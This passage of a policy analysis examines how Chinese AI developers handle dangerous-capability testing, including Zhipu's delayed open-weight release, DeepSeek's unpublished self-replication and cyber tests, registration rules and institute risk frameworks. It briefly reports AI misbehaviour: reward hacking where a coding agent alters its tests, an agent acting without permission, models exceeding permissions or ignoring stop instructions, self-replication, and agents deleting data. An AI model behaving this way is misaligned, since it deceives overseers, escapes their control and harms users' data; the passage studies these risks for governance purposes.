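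But Zhipu set the two-week length of the delay at the start, whereas under a framework with a halt commitment, the release would depend on the test results. DeepLearning.AI contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu cannot control access this way once the weights are public. The delay may have been more useful to the security partners, who could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had it.

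It is too early to say whether Zhipu will repeat the exercise for other risks. GLM-5.3 is a single case, and there is no sign of similar results for biological weapons or loss of control. Moonshot, which was not among the original seventeen signatories, has also acted on cyber risk. Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot's Kimi models had new curbs on offensive cyber use.

### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

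Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for self-replication and cyber offence but did not disclose the evaluations. In a typical self-replication test, researchers give a model control of a computer and see whether it can copy its own weights and start a working copy elsewhere. Cyber offence tests check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems.

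Self-replication could make it harder to shut down a system that had escaped human control, and many frameworks have a threshold for cyberattacks. The alliance commitments do not require testing for either capability. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek has tested more than it promised to, and more than its public documents show.

Zhang and colleagues do not say which models DeepSeek tested, when it tested them or what it found. They cite another source for the claim and use the word "reportedly". The tests could have been a serious part of the release process or an experiment by a few researchers, and it is unclear whether a bad result would have delayed a release.

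DeepSeek might have had good reason to keep the details private, since describing a successful attack in full could help criminals. It could still have published an overall score, as Zhipu did. A reassuring score would have been good publicity, while a worrying one might have attracted regulators or foreign critics, so the lack of a published score could be a mildly bad sign. But many companies keep internal tests private out of habit, and DeepSeek had no clear duty to publish its results.

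The gap is more noticeable because the company is unusually open in other ways. Anyone can download its main models, and its staff have joined public debates on regulation. They and colleagues at Alibaba contributed to an article in *Science* that describes China's rules as friendly to innovation and openness and calls for a single AI law.

Some of DeepSeek's technical work also bears on safety, including its methods for limiting reward hacking by agents, which Concordia AI covered in October 2026. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests meant to check its code. Work on this problem can make agents more reliable and may reveal early signs of deception, but it doesn't show how much harm a model could do if someone misused it.

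DeepSeek therefore belongs on level 2, but only tentatively. The Future of Life Institute found no public sign that outsiders had tested V4 before its release, and no programme that pays researchers to report ways around its safeguards. If DeepSeek published its self-replication and cyber results, it would move to level 3.

### Alibaba and the other developers

Alibaba has published more about its models' behaviour than about their dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised its results on general safety benchmarks and its openness about misalignment. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission.

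This praise is hard to reconcile with the institute's grading sheet, which has no entry on misalignment for Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba's disclosures most likely concerned the incident or another model. They were still useful, because an account of a failure can be more informative than a general promise to test. But Alibaba does not seem to have published a test of how much Qwen could help an attacker or someone trying to make weapons.

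There is much less evidence about the remaining developers. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. A department can give safety staff more influence, particularly if it has a say over releases, but its existence does not show what it tests. MiniMax and 01.AI have more to explain because they promised frameworks in the Seoul commitments.

Little is on record about Baidu, Tencent and Huawei beyond their signatures and whatever they may have disclosed through CAICT. One or more of them could be among the three developers that Concordia AI found to have published risk evaluations. They are at the bottom of the table for lack of evidence, which does not mean that they test less than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

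### What outsiders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because it relies on public information, it has difficulty telling whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. For example, the institute records that Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but it has no details of what those evaluations covered. Zhipu told the institute that it commissioned no outside testing of the model before release.

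For most Chinese developers, outsiders cannot see:

- which dangerous capabilities the company tested for before release, if any;
- whether testers used a version of the model without its refusals, which gives a better idea of what it can do;
- whether a result has ever delayed or changed a release that the company did not announce;
- how well the company protects unreleased weights;
- what its own staff do with a model before the public gets it.

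Western companies also keep some of this private. The institute does not assess how well any of the nine protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Chinese regulators may know more than the public does because they register chatbots, though mostly about content.

Independent testing can fill part of the gap. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it began in 2025 with models from fifteen developers worldwide, including DeepSeek. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The thresholds are Concordia AI's own, so crossing one does not oblige a developer to act.

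Open weights make such testing easier, because researchers can run the model themselves and remove its refusals. Outsiders may learn more about what DeepSeek's models can do than about what a closed Western model can do, even if its developer publishes a long safety report. But they can only start once the weights are public, when it is too late to withhold them. Their results also cannot show what DeepSeek knew before release.

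CAICT is in a better position to find out because it has regular contact with the companies, and it has published some of its test results. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes CAICT's November 2025 report as the first full publication of its security results for coding models. The fifteen models tested included two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers can learn that some Chinese models posed high risks, but usually not which company made them or whether it fixed the problem.

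## Whether the alliance route changed company practice

The alliance's clearest effect on its signatories was the July 2025 disclosure exercise, in which eighteen companies described their safety measures under headings matching the six commitments. There is little sign that the alliance moved any company toward capability thresholds. Zhipu is the only signatory known to have helped write a detailed text about thresholds, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), but it worked with Concordia AI rather than the alliance and had already accepted the idea of thresholds at Seoul.

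At least five things could have changed how Chinese developers handle dangerous capabilities. Each should produce a different pattern in when new practices appear, how companies describe them, and which companies have them.

| Possible cause | Timing | Wording | Who adopts | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western example | Soon after rivals publish a framework or hold back a model | Capability thresholds, "critical" levels | Companies that compete abroad, whatever they signed | Companies that sell mainly in China |
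| Seoul participation | By the Paris summit of February 2025 | Intolerable risks, thresholds, a halt | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | The fourteen that signed only the alliance text |
| Alliance brokering | After December 2024, above all when CAICT asks | Risk baselines, safety teams, open-source measures | Alliance signatories | Developers that stayed out |
| Binding rules and official standards | When a rule takes effect | The regulator's risk categories | Every company with a public chatbot | Companies with no public service |
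| Research institutes | After July 2025 | Yellow lines and red lines | Companies that work with the institutes | Companies without such ties |

A developer might also become more careful because its own model had become dangerous. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from peer emulation, since Chinese models have generally reached a given ability some time after the best Western ones.

### Western example and the Seoul deadline

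Outside China, the Seoul commitments seem to have worked fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit opened. By March 2025, just after the commitments' deadline, METR listed eleven companies with frameworks, including xAI, whose framework was a draft. Only Nvidia was added in the next nine months. If companies had only been copying each other, frameworks would probably have appeared more steadily. All twelve companies had joined the Seoul commitments by the deadline, Nvidia and Magic only in February 2025, although some may have joined because they were planning a framework anyway.

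None of the dual signatories published a framework for severe risks. As of December 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no such framework. METR lists the three Chinese companies, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, along with IBM and Samsung, which had published only other kinds of document. If the eight were drawn at random from the twenty, they would include all three Chinese companies about one time in twenty. Something probably held the Chinese companies back, but it may have been their size rather than their nationality, since most of the other companies without a framework were not leading developers either.

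For a long time, the example of Western companies had little visible effect on Chinese developers. Almost three years passed between Anthropic's first framework and Zhipu's decision in August 2026 to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3. CAICT had studied such frameworks since early 2024, so Chinese developers could easily have learned about them. The August decision fits the peer explanation better, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already restricting access to their strongest hacking models. Moonshot also restricted cyber use. But Zhipu and Moonshot may have been reacting to what their own models could do. Even if Zhipu was copying a rival's caution, it did not adopt thresholds.

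### Signatories compared with other developers

The disclosures are good evidence of the alliance's influence because no other cause explains why eighteen companies would describe their practices in the same month under the same six headings. They are weaker evidence that the companies changed their practices, because CAICT does not report when the 43 practices it counted were introduced. A red-teaming procedure from 2023 would count as much as one from 2025.

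Comparing the three dual signatories with the fourteen companies that signed only the alliance text gives little evidence of a further effect. Zhipu, a dual signatory, is the only one of the seventeen known to have published hacking results and treated them as a reason for caution, but a company picked at random from the seventeen would be a dual signatory about 18 percent of the time. The other two dual signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, have no more to show than most of the fourteen. Several of the fourteen, such as Megvii, do not compete in frontier models, so the useful comparison is even smaller.

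The companies also chose what to sign. Zhipu grew out of technology developed at Tsinghua University, which Elmgren and colleagues describe as the organisational hub of CnAISDA. Zhipu's ties to people who worry about AI risk could explain both its early signature at Seoul and its later caution, in which case signing would not have caused the caution.

The Future of Life Institute calls Zhipu more transparent than Alibaba and DeepSeek, the other Chinese companies in its index. All three made the same six promises in December 2024, so the alliance text alone cannot explain the difference.

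Comparing the alliance signatories with developers that signed neither text is also inconclusive. Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest were absent from both original lists. None had published a framework by December 2025, but no alliance signatory had either. One company from each group has acted on cyber risk. But some of the four may have joined the alliance commitments since. They also face the same registration rules as the signatories, which would make the two groups more alike whatever effect the alliance had.

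Self-selection could also make the alliance look more effective than it was. Its signatories include several of China's largest technology companies, which can afford safety teams and would probably have had them anyway. A fairer test would compare each company's practices before and after December 2024, but neither CAICT nor the companies have published the dates needed to do this.

### Whether a domestic pledge eased the foreign signature

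Zhipu signed at Seoul in May 2024 and accepted the alliance commitments seven months later. MiniMax and 01.AI may have signed in the opposite order, since they signed the alliance text in December 2024 and the British government added them to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025.

On 28 January 2025, Singer suggested that the alliance commitments could foreshadow more Chinese signatures on the Seoul text. In his account, Beijing often launches a domestic project shortly before it joins a similar foreign one, as it did before the Bletchley summit. Ten days after he made the suggestion, two more Chinese companies had signed the Seoul text.

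If companies had been waiting for domestic approval, however, more of them should have joined the Seoul commitments afterwards. Of the sixteen alliance signatories that had not signed at Seoul, only two joined later. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all vice-chairs of the alliance in 2019, did not. Zhipu's early signature also shows that a company could join without a Chinese text to cite.

The approaching Paris summit is at least as good an explanation for the timing. The British government added Nvidia and the American start-up Magic on the same day, and neither needed approval from a Chinese alliance. MiniMax and 01.AI may also have agreed before they were listed in December. MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment but got no reply, so the date of their agreement is unconfirmed.

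According to MLex, Alibaba and Tencent backed MiniMax, and Tencent and Alibaba companies also backed Zhipu. Both start-ups accepted the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest alliance signatories, did not. This suggests that Beijing tolerated a Seoul signature, at least from a start-up, and that the large companies had their own reasons for not signing.

Domestic approval may still have reassured two small companies with less access to officials. The evidence fits a modest effect of this kind but can also be explained without one. Neither company produced a framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

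### What binding rules explain

Registration explains more of Chinese companies' everyday safety work than any pledge does. The Cyberspace Administration's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Zhang and colleagues explain that Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register before release. Under Article 4, their models should uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and fair commercial dealing, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

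A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific requirements. It is formally a recommended standard, but it gives the criteria for the assessment, so a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. The procedure has two parts:

1. The company keeps documents to show that its training data complied with the rules, that it followed the rules on annotating the data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the model in use.
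2. It tests the model against the standard's 31 risks, such as discrimination and unreliable service.

The standard's numerical pass marks limit harmful answers, so they measure how a model behaves rather than what it could do if someone removed its refusals, which is what a capability threshold concerns. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem too generous in treating the pass marks as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" requirements.

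The record is consistent with binding rules being the main influence. Chinese developers commonly test for the problems that regulators list, but rarely publish tests for other problems. The rules may have slowed the spread of dangerous capability evaluations, because a safety team with a registration deadline will work on the 31 risks first. But the rules cannot explain Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3, which no national rule required.

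Officials considered going further. In a February 2024 draft of the standard, they told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Those risks are not among the categories in the April 2025 standard as Zhang and colleagues describe it. It is unclear why TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, left them out.

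The same committee returned to them in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which is non-binding guidance. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skills non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and says AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets, and proposes registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". This resembles a capability threshold, but the government would set it, and reaching it would lead to registration and lifelong protection requirements instead of a decision about release.

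Three months before the alliance commitments, TC260 published an official Chinese text that named catastrophic risks and used the idea of a threshold. The alliance's drafters could draw on this text but left both out, so the omission is hard to explain by the foreign origin of the idea.

The September 2025 update of TC260's framework made "prevent loss of control" a governing principle, and a third version followed in September 2026. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 wrote emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with four levels of severity. It released the draft in December 2024, the same month the alliance's signatories promised emergency procedures. A company that has since written an emergency plan could have been responding to either the guidelines or the alliance's commitments.

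Newer rules mostly address one application at a time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written with contributors from Chinese and foreign organisations, lists measures on labelling AI-generated content, human-like interaction and agents. The case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows where the alliance can fit into this kind of regulation. In early 2026, the agent spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning in February, and in March the national computer emergency team cautioned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

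The alliance responded with useful, detailed guidance on monitoring such agents and shutting them down when they behave abnormally, but only after officials had warned about them. It may well take up capability thresholds in the same way, once its ministry wants them.

### The research institutes' red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. It sorts models into three zones, and those in the green zone need only standard measures. Yellow lines are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and red lines mark unacceptable risks.

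The framework recommends that developers analyze risk throughout a model's life. Before training, they would use scaling laws, which relate performance to factors such as computing power, to estimate what the model will be able to do. They would then test it before release and monitor it afterwards. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the prescribed tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks of biological knowledge and research skills. The framework thus connects tests to decisions, which the alliance commitments do not do.

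In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory evaluated models against its own red and yellow lines in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, and describe good practice spreading more widely through "locally grown institutions". Western example may therefore have reached China partly through the institutes, so its influence is difficult to separate from theirs.

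Zhipu provides the best evidence that the institutes have influenced a company. Three of its staff and five from Concordia AI are named as contributors to the open-weight framework of November 2026, a companion to the second version of the Shanghai framework. It sets out what developers should do when they are considering whether to publish a model's weights:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
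| Green | Risk is acceptable even if others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or restrict access |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and re-evaluate |

Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights or monitor every copy. They also want developers to test what an attacker could get from a model after retraining it. These proposals partly specify what the promise of "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" could mean for the alliance's signatories, many of which publish weights.

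However, the document doesn't amount to a frontier safety framework for Zhipu, because it makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to any of them. It refers readers to the Shanghai framework for specific red lines. It also calls for a "holistic judgment" that weighs a model's abilities, its likely users and setting, and society's resilience, which leaves a developer considerable freedom. It mentions restrictions on development in the red zone in general terms, but its specific instructions for that zone cover only release. If Zhipu adopted the document as its own policy, with named decision-makers and tests, it would probably become the first Chinese company with such a framework.

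Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, and write that Zhipu published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Requiring completed evaluations would be a stronger condition than a fixed two-week wait. But they cite Zhipu's announcement of 14 August, made before the delay ended, which is better evidence of what Zhipu planned than of what it did.

Zhipu's co-authored text uses yellow and red lines rather than the alliance's "risk baselines" or OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", which suggests that the institutes had the most influence on its wording. The timing is also consistent with this. However, Zhipu is only one company, and it may have approached Concordia AI because it had already decided to be careful.

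Other institutes are spreading similar ideas. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance developed. According to the World Internet Conference, these tests found that some models exceed their permissions or do not stop when a human tells them to. The conference's own report recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

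Staff from CAICT and from nine alliance signatories or their corporate groups, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, contributed to that report or commented on it. The report does not represent their employers' positions, but their involvement makes it even less likely that the companies failed to act because they didn't know about thresholds.

### A first step or a substitute

The argument that the pledge is a first step is based on how Chinese regulation often develops. Singer points to the alliance's earlier pledges, although the 2019–2020 precedent is weaker than he suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese scholarship on a shift from "soft law first" toward combining soft and binding rules. The disclosures fit this pattern because they give officials an idea of what companies already do and could accept as a requirement. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard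 for managing AI risks.

A regulation that copied the alliance commitments would still not require frontier safety frameworks. It could make safety teams, red-teaming and disclosure compulsory while leaving each company to decide what counts as too dangerous. The pledge would lead to thresholds only if someone added them along the way, which CAICT could have done in the July 2025 text but did not.

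Critics could argue instead that the pledge replaces frameworks. A signatory can tell customers and foreign observers that it has made safety commitments, and few will check whether these include a threshold. The World Internet Conference's report, for example, credits frontier developers with joint commitments on "capability thresholds" and release decisions, citing the Seoul and alliance texts together in a footnote, though only the Seoul text contains thresholds.

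No company is known to have planned a framework and dropped it after signing the pledge, which is the evidence needed to show that the pledge displaced frameworks. No Chinese developer had published one before December 2024, so there was little to displace, and Zhipu moved closer to thresholds after it signed. The pledge probably made it a little easier for companies to do nothing, especially those that had also signed the Seoul commitments, because they could point to a domestic exercise when asked about the document they owed under those commitments. The argument that the pledge was a first step has somewhat better support, but the evidence mainly concerns ordinary safety management.

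### The case for requiring frameworks

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators stop relying on voluntary adoption. A developer would have to maintain a frontier safety framework and pass dangerous capability evaluations before its model could enter the generative AI registry.

Zhang and colleagues start from China's four-phase emergency system, in which officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, respond, and then rebuild and learn from what happened. Thresholds and safeguards that a company chooses in advance belong to the first phase. Regular capability tests belong to the second, and they compare these tests to the seismic monitoring that warns of earthquakes. Officials already treat AI incidents as a possible national emergency, so regulators could present the requirement as an extension of a Chinese system instead of a foreign import.

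The national standard could include both the framework and the evaluations. The framework would be added to the documents that a company must keep. It would name, at a minimum, several thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards required at each. The evaluations would be added to the existing tests for the 31 risks, and regulators could require the Shanghai AI Laboratory's set. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe the safeguards themselves. A national AI law is another possible route. The State Council has repeatedly indicated that AI legislation is being drafted, and a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment.

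The record of voluntary promises supports the proposal. The three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments promised frameworks but did not deliver them, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A regulator that controls registration can refuse approval, which neither the alliance nor the Seoul governments could do.

Compulsory frameworks could still be poor. Stelling and colleagues note that legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account, even though they are vague. Zhang and colleagues concede that companies may underreport, that government requirements may become rigid, and that frameworks work best for risks that developers can foresee and measure.

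The registry also has gaps that matter for frontier models. It covers services offered to the public, so a company could use a more dangerous model internally without registering it. Testing only the official version of an open-weight model would be inadequate, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Regulators would need to test modified versions too, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

The proposal would also shift responsibility between agencies. The Cyberspace Administration issued the registration rules, while the alliance works under the industry ministry. CAICT could supply tests and advice, but a body outside the alliance would decide whether to approve a model.
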